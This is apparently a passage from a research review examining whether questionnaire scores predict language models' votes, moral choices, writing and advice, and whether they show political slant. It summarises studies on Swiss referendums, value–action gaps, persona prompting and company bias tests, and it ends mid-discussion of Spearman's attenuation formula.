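| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

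Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Even if every refusal counted as a no, it would have voted yes about 48% of the time in Romansh, nearly three times as often as in German. These shifts between languages didn't follow the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, so the models weren't adopting the politics of each language's speakers.

More information made little difference to most models, which gave the same answer at all three lengths on 81% to 96% of votes. But Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received both sides' arguments, although it answered only 36 of the questions in that version.

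### Other reasons for the shift

Smartvote offers four answers, while a referendum offers only yes or no. Under the squared formula, "rather yes" against "rather no" still counts as 75% agreement, whereas opposite votes in a referendum count as none, so the fall in agreement between the two tests means little by itself. A change of scale can in principle also reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it can't. This could happen if a model disagreed with one party often but mildly and with another rarely but strongly. In practice, the squared formula tends to favour centrist parties, because their members give milder answers, so dropping it should have moved the models away from the centre. The simplest check would be to recode the Smartvote answers as yes or no and recalculate the agreement with each party.

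The official text is a more serious problem because the government writes it. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976), published on droit-bilingue.ch, requires the text to be objective and to take into account the arguments of the committee behind an initiative. Still, Swissinfo's *Content of voting booklet found to often decide Swiss votes* describes research that found the voting documents have a surprisingly large effect on how people vote. The researcher added that the framing of popular initiatives reflects the government's position. Parliamentary auditors reported isolated shortcomings in the official information before four votes, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal council rejects criticism of communication before votes* (2024).

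If the summary leans towards the government's view, a model that relies on it will vote like a governing party. DeepSeek may be an example, since it followed the government's recommendation on 89% of votes and the Centre's on 88%. Barmettler reads this as centrism rather than deference to the government, but the two figures are too close to show which it is. Comparing text lengths doesn't show this either, because all three versions contain the same government summary. A better test would give models a second summary written by the proposal's supporters. Researchers could also measure the slant of each text. Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023) set out to do this in *Voting Booklet Bias*, using a program that classifies statements in the booklet as for, against or neutral.

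Some models may have reproduced results from their training data. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals and Claude on 46. Each matched 12 of the 13 results in which the winning side got 55% or less. Random guessing would do that well less than once in 500 attempts. A neutral summary should not reveal who will win a vote that close, but the prompts also included the date, which could have helped the models identify the vote.

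Memory could explain both the match with the results and the shift in party agreement. Barmettler accepts only the first, because knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that votes for the winning side will agree with each party as often as that party wins. If the Centre was on the winning side in 85% of the votes and the SP in 50%, the model would look centrist whatever its own politics.

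To check whether models had memorized the results, Barmettler compared how often they matched the outcomes of votes held before and after their release. Cohere's Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 62.5%, with only eight later votes for each. The small drops are reassuring about these two models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too recent for the test. The latter two also answered most consistently across languages, as would be expected if they had memorized the results.

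Some of the eight models may therefore have reached the centre by remembering results, others by following the official text, and two by rejecting nearly everything. The study shows that the left lean on Smartvote did not appear in the models' votes on these ballots, but it is weaker evidence that models become centrists when they face practical trade-offs.

### Endorsing a value and choosing an action

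Researchers have made similar comparisons with values instead of policies. Most of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include power, security, tradition, benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard 40-item questionnaire on these values. They then turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a parent is upset that their ex plans to take their three-year-old son to play on a bouncy castle at a new partner's house. The parents had agreed to discuss introducing him to new partners first. The four options, each expressing a different value, are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the agreement, to focus on the boy's enjoyment, or to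 remind the ex of the family's traditions.

For each value, the researchers compared the questionnaire score with how often the model chose the matching action. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who took both tests. Each correlation uses only ten values, so the difference between models and people isn't meaningful. When the action test repeated a question, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, which limits how well any questionnaire could predict their choices.

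Huang and colleagues call the result a knowledge–action gap, but the choices may not reveal much about values. The ten models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, and with the human average at 0.99. If one option in each question is better advice, respondents with different values will choose it. Proposing a meeting, for example, is sensible whether someone cares most about security, benevolence or getting their own way. Such similar choices also leave little difference between models for a questionnaire to predict.

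*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 narrower values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic. The models stated whether they agreed with a value in a setting, then chose between an action that expressed it and one that rejected it. In a question about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. That choice could reflect a hidden preference for power or just an ordinary idea of what managers do.

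The headline results look poor, with average scores of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5, where 1 is a perfect match. But these are F1 scores, calculated as

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

where B is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times and M is the number of mismatches. Cases in which it accepted the value both times don't count, although they are the most common kind. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values but always chooses the action that expresses the value. Its statements and choices match 80% of the time, yet its score is 0.

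Across all cases, the seven models' statements and choices disagreed only 14% to 19% of the time. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the test, since a language model wrote the actions and people from the relevant countries judged 88% of a sample correct.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, paired 23 general questions with specific cases. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also had a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five, but when swerving would kill two people instead of one, it kept the car on course. Gu and colleagues measure the change as

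deviation = |share of cases in which the model follows the principle − share of general questions in which it endorses it|

If a model endorses a principle in all ten wordings of the general question and follows it in six of ten cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The car example is a real departure from counting lives, since two deaths are still fewer than five. Other items are less convincing. The researchers asked whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, then had them fill a gap in a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". Neither answer is neutral, so the item gives models no way to avoid stereotypes. The researchers also varied the cases to find the point where a model would change its answer, so the average deviation depends partly on how far they varied them.

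Claude 3.7 Sonnet was neutral on 84% of the general questions, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. How researchers treat neutral answers can decide the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models. General preferences predicted forced choices in specific cases much better when models could stay neutral on the general questions, which removed their weakest preferences. When the models could also decline to choose in the specific cases, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

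All these choices are also hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises Gu and colleagues for using the economists' term "revealed preference" for choices that have no consequences for the model. In its own experiment, 20 models had to carry out whichever task they chose, such as a longer or shorter version of the same job. The models' preferences were again similar.

### Predicting choices from earlier choices

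A model's choices can be predictable even if its explanation of them isn't reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four features, each rated low, medium or high. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. The model picked the drug it expected to produce the better result after five years and named the feature that mattered most.

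From 400 such problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature. The probability p of choosing drug A is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ b × d

where d is A's advantage over B on a feature, from −2 to 2, b is the weight of that feature, and b₀ allows for a general preference for the first option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5, and b₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and the other features are equal. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model chooses A about 27% of the time, and safety is the feature that explains its preference for B.

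Across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning, this method correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The feature that the model named matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. Some, but not all, of these mismatches were near ties. When the two features differed, deleting the inferred one changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named one.

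So models can have steady priorities that they describe poorly. A sample of similar choices may predict a model's choices better than the model's own explanation does. The study doesn't show whether those priorities hold for other kinds of problems, because the new problems had the same format and features as the old ones.

### Values supplied by a prompt

Models do act on values when a prompt tells them to. Huang and colleagues found that four models identified the action matching a given value 88.7% of the time on average. When the models were told to choose as someone who holds that value, Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average. Models whose questionnaire scores barely predicted their choices could still follow an assigned value on the same questions most of the time.

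In an experiment from 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether moral prompts would change how much GPT-3 gave to charity. They first searched for sentences that raised its score on each foundation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They then placed one of these sentences before a conversation in which someone asks for a donation to Save the Children. If the model agreed to give, it chose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. These are the average amounts over 20 runs:

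| Instruction | Average donation |
|---|---|
| None | $92.66 |
| Care: "You do not like to cause harm." | $88.09 |
| Authority: "You believe in traditional roles." | $97.71 |
| Loyalty: "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $144.87 |
| "You are politically liberal." | $95.86 |
| "You are politically conservative." | $23.93 |

The model gave 39% less with the care sentence than with the loyalty sentence. Most of that difference comes from the loyalty sentence, since the care sentence lowered donations by only 5% compared with no instruction. The loyalty sentence also mentions sacrifice, which could encourage giving even without any change in values. The political results don't fit the moral ones. Conservatives usually put more weight on loyalty and authority, and the sentences for both values raised donations, yet the conservative instruction cut donations by about three quarters.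 Abdulhai and colleagues also cite research in which American conservatives gave more than liberals.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether assigned values change behaviour as they do in people. They gave seven models short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a sentence explaining the value. In one task, a game, the player has 15 shekels and can either keep them or give them up, in which case a partner and a charity each receive 15 shekels.

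The researchers calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour, in the models and in published human data, and then correlated the two sets of results. The average correlation across models was 0.78 for the charity game, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.45 for the choice of causes to support and 0.39 for helping others. The human results for the game come from only 46 Israeli business students, so that comparison is less precise than it looks. Models told to value tradition and security, or power and achievement, also agreed more with conservative statements than models told to value independence or the welfare of others. People show the same pattern.

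### Why changing a value isn't the same as predicting behaviour

These experiments show that a prompt about values can change both a model's questionnaire score and its behaviour. They don't show that a model's default score predicts what it does by default. Take two models and a made-up loyalty test:

| | Loyalty score | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no instruction | 2.0 | $100 |
| Model A, told to value loyalty | 4.5 | $145 |
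| Model B, no instruction | 3.0 | $80 |
| Model B, told to value loyalty | 4.5 | $140 |

The instruction raises both models' scores and donations. But by default, model B scores higher and gives less, so using questionnaire scores to predict which model is more generous would give the wrong answer. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that a consistent bias in questionnaire scores may suggest a consistent bias in other behaviour. The donation experiment can't support this argument because it only varied the instructions given to one model.

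An instruction can make a model act like someone who greatly values power, but current models differ little from one another by default. The details of a concrete case may therefore outweigh these small differences.

An instruction is also still in the prompt when the model makes its choice, while a questionnaire score usually isn't, since researchers run the two tests separately. Gu and colleagues kept them apart because a model that can see its earlier statement tends to stay consistent with it.

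Some models make little use of questionnaire answers even when the answers are in the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a value with a questionnaire completed by a model that had been given that description. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the questionnaire worked about as well as the description (correlations with human behaviour of 0.68 and 0.66). For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.56 with the description to 0.17 with the questionnaire.

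Mahajan and colleagues came closest to connecting questionnaire answers with choices in concrete cases. They put each model's stated preferences into its system prompt and then gave it a set of dilemmas about AI risks. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their stated preferences.

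## Questionnaire answers compared with everyday writing and advice

In the referendum and dilemma studies, models chose between options that researchers had written. Users more often ask for a letter, a recommendation or advice. Two studies compare questionnaire scores with models' responses to such requests. Neither uses a political questionnaire, so the evidence on political slant comes mainly from separate studies of what models write about political issues.

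### Reference letters, housing and advice

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models three psychological tests, each paired with an everyday task. The sexism test was the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which has 22 statements such as "Women are too easily offended." The racism test was the eight-item Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, which includes an item on whether Black Americans have gotten less than they deserve. The third test was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ).

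In the sexism task, each model wrote 24 reference letters for a woman called Kelly and 24 for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. A program counted words from five lists. Three contain words more typical of letters for men, such as "leader" and "outstanding", and two contain words more typical of letters for women. For a male-typed list the score is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of a listed word in men's letters / odds of a listed word in women's letters

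If such words make up 3% of the men's letters and 2% of the women's, the ratio is (0.03/0.97) / (0.02/0.98), or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The word lists are crude because the program matches the beginnings of words. The "agentic" list includes "do", so "document" and "dozen" would count as signs of an assertive personality.

In the racism test, the models recommended Chicago neighbourhoods to white and Black users. In the morality test, they gave free-text advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a particular action. The score for loyalty, one of five moral foundations, is the share of loyalty dilemmas in which the model recommended the loyal action or advised against the disloyal one. GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels in 88 of 100 sampled cases. Advice that favoured neither side appears to lower a foundation's score, so a model that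 often hedges would score low on all five.

### Reliable on punctuation, unreliable on order

Before comparing tests with tasks, the researchers checked how often a model gave exactly the same answer after a small change to the test. These are averages of the published figures for all 17 models:

| Change | Sexism test | Racism test | MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item reworded | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
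| Answer options in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Most models stayed within the human range on reworded items. That range was lenient, because a model fell outside it only if it would be an outlier among the 144 people who passed the attention checks.

Reversing the options is a fairer test, since the question stays the same and people's answers hardly change. Under reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, about what random guessing among six options would give. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism test. Guessing would have kept about a quarter of them, so the model was probably choosing by position or label. Gemma kept all of its answers when only the punctuation changed, so a researcher who checked only that would have judged it perfectly reliable.

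Large models can still change many of their answers. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 78% of its answers on the sexism test but only 47% on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). However, the measure counts a move from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" as a changed answer, even though such a move barely affects the total score.

### Tests that agree with each other and not with the tasks

Scores on the tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and valuing authority correlated moderately with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Models that valued fairness agreed slightly less with hostile sexism. By this standard the tests have convergent validity, though a shared tendency to give socially approved answers could produce the same pattern.

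The correlations with the tasks were mostly weak or in the wrong direction. Jung and colleagues call a correlation weak from 0.10, moderate from 0.40 and strong from 0.70.

| Test score | Expected correlation with the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Positive | Negative, in the moderate-to-strong range |
| Racism | Positive | Negative, in the moderate-to-strong range |
| Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Positive for each | Negative or weakly positive for each |

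The models that rejected racist statements most firmly tended to show the largest differences between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white users and to Black users. This comparison covers only 16 models, because one followed the task instructions too poorly to be scored. With a sample this small, chance could produce a moderate correlation but is unlikely to produce a strong negative one.

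Model size may explain the racism result. Housing scores ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Among the 14 models whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and housing score is 0.79. To send Black users to mostly Black neighbourhoods, a model has to identify those neighbourhoods, and a very small model may be unable to. Larger models are also better at recognising and rejecting racist statements. If both are true, the questionnaire and the housing task will correlate negatively across models of different sizes, even if a model's attitudes have no effect on either. Comparing models of similar size and general knowledge would help to test this explanation.

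Jung and colleagues suggest another reason. A blunt statement about women or Black people can trigger behaviour that the model learned in safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter doesn't look sensitive. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models that passed explicit tests of social bias still showed stereotyped associations on a word-association test, much as some people endorse equality and still have subtle biases.

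The test and the task may also measure different things. A model can disagree that women are too easily offended and still describe Kelly as warm and Joseph as a leader. In the housing task, a model that pays more attention to race might acknowledge discrimination, and so score as less racist on the questionnaire, yet tailor its recommendations more to the user's race. The study pairs each test with only one task, so it can't show whether the questionnaire would predict some other behaviour better.

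### What the moral advice had in common

The models' moral advice differed much less than their housing recommendations:

| Foundation | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Care | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Purity | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

These ranges are so narrow that there is little difference between models for a questionnaire to predict. If one model follows fairness in 63% of dilemmas and another in 66%, a slight change in the set of dilemmas could reverse their ranking.

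In all 16 models, advice followed fairness most often (tied with care in one model) and authority least often, which resembles the liberal profile that recent models show on moral questionnaires. A correlation across models can't detect this agreement, because it only measures whether differences between models match. But the dilemmas may explain the order. If the fair action is usually also the sensible one, while obeying authority often means covering something up, any good adviser would produce the same order. The study has no human advice to compare with, so the match with the questionnaires is only suggestive.

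### Measuring how likely a reply is

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with realistic replies from eight open models, two each from Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model took 40-item and 21-item questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values, and 44-item and 10-item questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness.

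The realistic material was 104 questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. In an earlier project to find out which values each reply expresses, 681 people filled in the shorter questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply was tagged with security, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with how much people valued security.

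The models didn't write anything for the main comparison. The researchers gave a model each question and calculated how probable each of the five ready-made replies was. They then scored each value c as

score(c) = (1 / |S|) × Σₛ [ (1 / |Rₛ|) × Σᵣ log P(r | s) ]

Here S is the set of questions that have at least one reply tagged with the value, Rₛ is the set of tagged replies to question s, and P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write exactly reply r. Suppose two replies to one question are tagged with security and have log-probabilities of −40 and −60, and one reply to another question is tagged with security and has a log-probability of −90. The average for the first question is −50, so the score is (−50 − 90) / 2 = −70. Averaging within each question first keeps a question with many tagged replies from dominating the score.

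The values can then be ranked by score for each model and compared with the ranking from a questionnaire. The average correlations across the eight models were:

| Comparison | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

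The models varied widely around the average. The correlation between reply probabilities and the long values questionnaire was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B, close to the average agreement between the two questionnaires, but −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. Most other values ranked higher in the replies for some models and lower for others, so no simple correction would make the two match.

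These correlations measure something different from those in the reference-letter study. Jung and colleagues rank models, to see whether the model with the highest sexism score also writes the most sexist letters. Song and colleagues rank the ten values inside one model, to see whether the value it endorses most is also the one it favours most in its replies. A questionnaire could predict one of these rankings but not the other.

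The gap between 0.74 and 0.3 probably somewhat exaggerates how poorly the questionnaires match the replies. The short questionnaires are cut-down versions of the long ones, so they should agree well even if neither predicts behaviour well. The probability of a whole reply also falls with every extra token. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, a 100-token reply has a log-probability of about −69, while a 50-token reply has about −35. If the replies tagged with tradition are longer, tradition will look less favoured. The researchers repeated the analysis using the average per token. Some correlations changed in size, but questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies.

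It is also unclear whether the models would write these replies themselves. When Song and colleagues sampled ten replies from a model and ranked them with the five ready-made ones, the best ready-made reply typically came fourth out of fifteen, so it was plausible, but the other four ranked lower. They describe their method as falling between a questionnaire and free writing.

The researchers also found that people identified more with replies that matched their own scores on the values questionnaire. They tested this by setting aside some of the human raters and predicting their ratings from everyone else's. So the weak match in models can't be explained by the questionnaires and replies having nothing in common.

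### Obvious questions and approved answers

The wording of a questionnaire item often reveals what it measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may express the same trait, but nothing in its wording indicates this. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value, accuracy averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the realistic replies, where 1 is perfect.

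This could explain why questionnaire profiles look coherent. On the 40-item values questionnaire, the value an item targets explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% when items were grouped at random. In the realistic replies, the tagged value explained no more of the variation than chance. A model that recognises items about benevolence can agree with all of them because kindness is an approved answer. Its answers will then be consistent, but they won't show how it behaves when nobody mentions kindness.

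Human ratings of the same replies did show some structure, but the tagged value explained only 8% of the variation, compared with 2% by chance. Realistic replies are about many things at once, so a weak pattern is normal even in people. Length and topic also affect a reply's log-probability much more than they affect how much a person agrees with it, which could hide a similarly weak pattern in the models.

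A more direct test rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make them less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the personality trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. The rewritten questionnaires also agreed better with the reply probabilities. Obvious wording therefore accounts for some of the coherence, especially for personality, but the values questionnaire kept most of its structure.

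Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the share explained by the targeted value from 42% to 61% on the original items, while the share stayed at about 45% on the disguised items. The difference had the same direction in all four pairs, but with only four pairs, even that falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.0625). Post-training also raised scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in only 7 of 12 on the replies.

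Political questionnaires have the same weakness, because any model trained on much political writing will recognise a statement about abortion or taxing the rich. The rewritten items covered only values and personality, so it is still unknown whether disguising political statements would change a model's apparent lean.

### Personas that change the questionnaire only

The researchers then told seven of the models to answer as a member of a group, such as left-wing or right-wing people, and compared the changes with real differences in the European Social Survey. For each group they listed how much each of the ten values rises or falls in the model (a) and in people (b), and calculated

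cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two patterns of change have the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
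| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The average similarity was 0.60 on the questionnaire and −0.03 on the replies. On the questionnaire, the changes were more than three times as large as the real differences between groups. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values of the groups they play.

A simpler cause may be that every persona prompt changed the reply probabilities in about the same way, regardless of what it said. In most of the pairs of reply scores, one persona's score is almost exactly the other's with the sign reversed (0.65 and −0.69, 0.62 and −0.59, 0.35 and −0.40). A shared change would produce such opposites because, in people, the values of the left and the right differ from the average in roughly opposite directions. If so, the left-wing persona's 0.65 is a coincidence rather than evidence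 that the model had become more left-wing.

This doesn't contradict the simulations in which political personas changed what agents wrote. Those agents could write anything, including slogans and party talking points. Here a right-wing persona could only change the probabilities of five prewritten replies, and it's possible that none of them resembles what the model would write in that role.

### Political slant in what models write

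Other researchers skip the questionnaire and measure political slant in written answers. *IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, combines 3,900 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Each combination has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 2.49 million prompts. A model is biased on an issue if it usually argues for one side when the request is neutral. The researchers found such biases on many issues, and the biases were very similar across models. On a smaller set of issues where they could compare the texts with voters' opinions, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

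For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to rate the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans did. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the raters saw less slant.

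In March 2026 the Financial Times measured which way each chatbot nudges its users in conversations, instead of looking at single texts. According to the news site Hvylya, Grok steered people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Those three moved most people slightly to the left, but they moved users who started on the far left back towards the centre. Grok likewise moved hardline conservatives towards the centre. The pattern held after allowing for the chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

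### Why the results differ

*IssueBench* and the perceived-slant study use American benchmarks, so a text that counts as left-leaning by those benchmarks could be centrist in a country where, for example, most parties support publicly funded health care.

How bias appears also depends on the task. A request for a blog post invites an argument, so the model has to choose a side or deliberately avoid one, while an answer to a policy question can be slanted by leaving out facts. In a conversation, the effect also depends on the user's existing views. A chatbot with a fixed centre-left position would push a conservative left and a communist right, so its average effect would change with the people in the sample even if its answers didn't.

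The slant measured in a text depends partly on who or what grades it. A classifier that labels each text as for or against a policy can miss sarcasm or a one-sided choice of examples, which readers may notice. But readers may also see slant in an accurate statement that is inconvenient for their side. The perceived-slant study partly addresses this by reporting judgments from both Democrats and Republicans. When both groups agree that an answer leans left, partisan resentment is a less convincing explanation, although their agreement doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

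Models' answers also change between tests. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a project that asked a dozen leading models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 American campaign. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, and the researchers found the chatbots "sensitive to steering". A single test can't show whether a slant is lasting or results from that week's news, a model update or the prompt.

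Despite these differences, the written answers broadly lean the same way as the questionnaire answers. Most models lean left in both, and Grok, the most frequent exception on questionnaires, was also the exception in the Financial Times test. This broad agreement is not enough to predict how slanted a particular model's essay on immigration will be.

### Tests run by the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on written answers rather than questionnaires. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from the left and the right. A GPT-5 model grades each answer for five faults:

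- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are relevant
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

On this definition, a model can be biased without leaning consistently left or right. A model that repeats angry language from both conservatives and liberals is biased in both cases, although the two might cancel out on a left-right scale. OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, with strongly charged liberal prompts affecting them most. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

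OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That estimate covers answers on all topics, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. The rate among political answers would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot on an election.

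Anthropic's paired-prompt test, published in November 2025, also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Grok and Claude scored almost the same, although they often get different results on tests of political position.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores can't be compared with each other. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally, and only a separate count of refusals would reveal the problem. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for both parties could do well on Anthropic's paired test and still favour one party when a user asks a neutral question. OpenAI's test covers that case, but its single grader has to decide which perspectives a fair answer should include, and the grader's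 own slant could affect that decision.

Self-testing adds a conflict of interest, since each company chose the definition of bias, the prompts and the grader, and benefits from a good result. A company can also train its models towards behaviour that scores well on its test. Anthropic published its prompts and grading method, and two competitors scored higher than Claude with its own grader. This makes simple favouritism less likely, but a company may still define bias as the kind it has already learned to reduce. An outside group could check by writing new prompts and having people from several parties grade the answers, without telling them which company's model wrote each one.

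## Whether the evidence shows that questionnaires fail to predict

Several of the studies above conclude that questionnaires don't predict what language models do. Part of that conclusion is well supported, because a model's average position often changes with the task. It is much harder to show that the models furthest left on a questionnaire aren't the furthest left elsewhere, and none of the political studies above tested enough models to settle the question.

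### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a model scores −4 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and someone concludes that it will write left-leaning policy briefs. The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The score is stable, so the model would score about the same if the researcher reworded the test.
2. The score reflects a lasting disposition and not just a way of handling questionnaires.
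3. That disposition also governs the task, which here is writing briefs.

If a model's score changes when researchers reorder the options or describe a different asker, that is evidence against stability. A habit of agreeing, or of giving approved answers, can be stable, so it counts against the disposition premise instead. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also challenges the disposition premise, arguing that a test calibrated on people need not measure the same trait in a model. The Swiss referendums and the reference letters seem to challenge the third premise, but a weak correlation between a test and a task shows only that at least one premise failed, not which one.

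There is some evidence that models have lasting dispositions. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as morality and emotional arousal. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "model" part is large if a model rates everything high, which is a response habit. The "model × word" part is large if a model rates particular words unusually and repeats those ratings when asked again. This part accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. A model's unusual ratings on one scale also matched its unusual ratings on other scales better than they matched other models' unusual ratings. So models differ in ways that a general response habit can't explain, though Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour.

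### A shifted average or a different order

A prediction from questionnaire to task can fail in two ways. Here are three made-up models, with negative scores meaning left:

| | Questionnaire | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Model B | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Model C | −2 | +2 | −3 |

On task 1, every model is four points further right than on the questionnaire. The questionnaire average is therefore wrong for this task, but the ranking of the models is exactly right, and anyone who knows about the shift can correct for it. On task 2, the average is −3, the same as on the questionnaire, but the order of the models has changed, with a rank correlation of −0.5. Someone who used the questionnaire to choose the least left-wing model for task 2 would choose C, but the least left-wing model on that task is A.

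All eight models in the Swiss study moved in the same direction, which is good evidence that the average shifted. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift outside politics, with models putting more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in direct tests of their preferences than in strategic games. Neither result shows that the order of the models changed.

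### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman published the formula for it in 1904:

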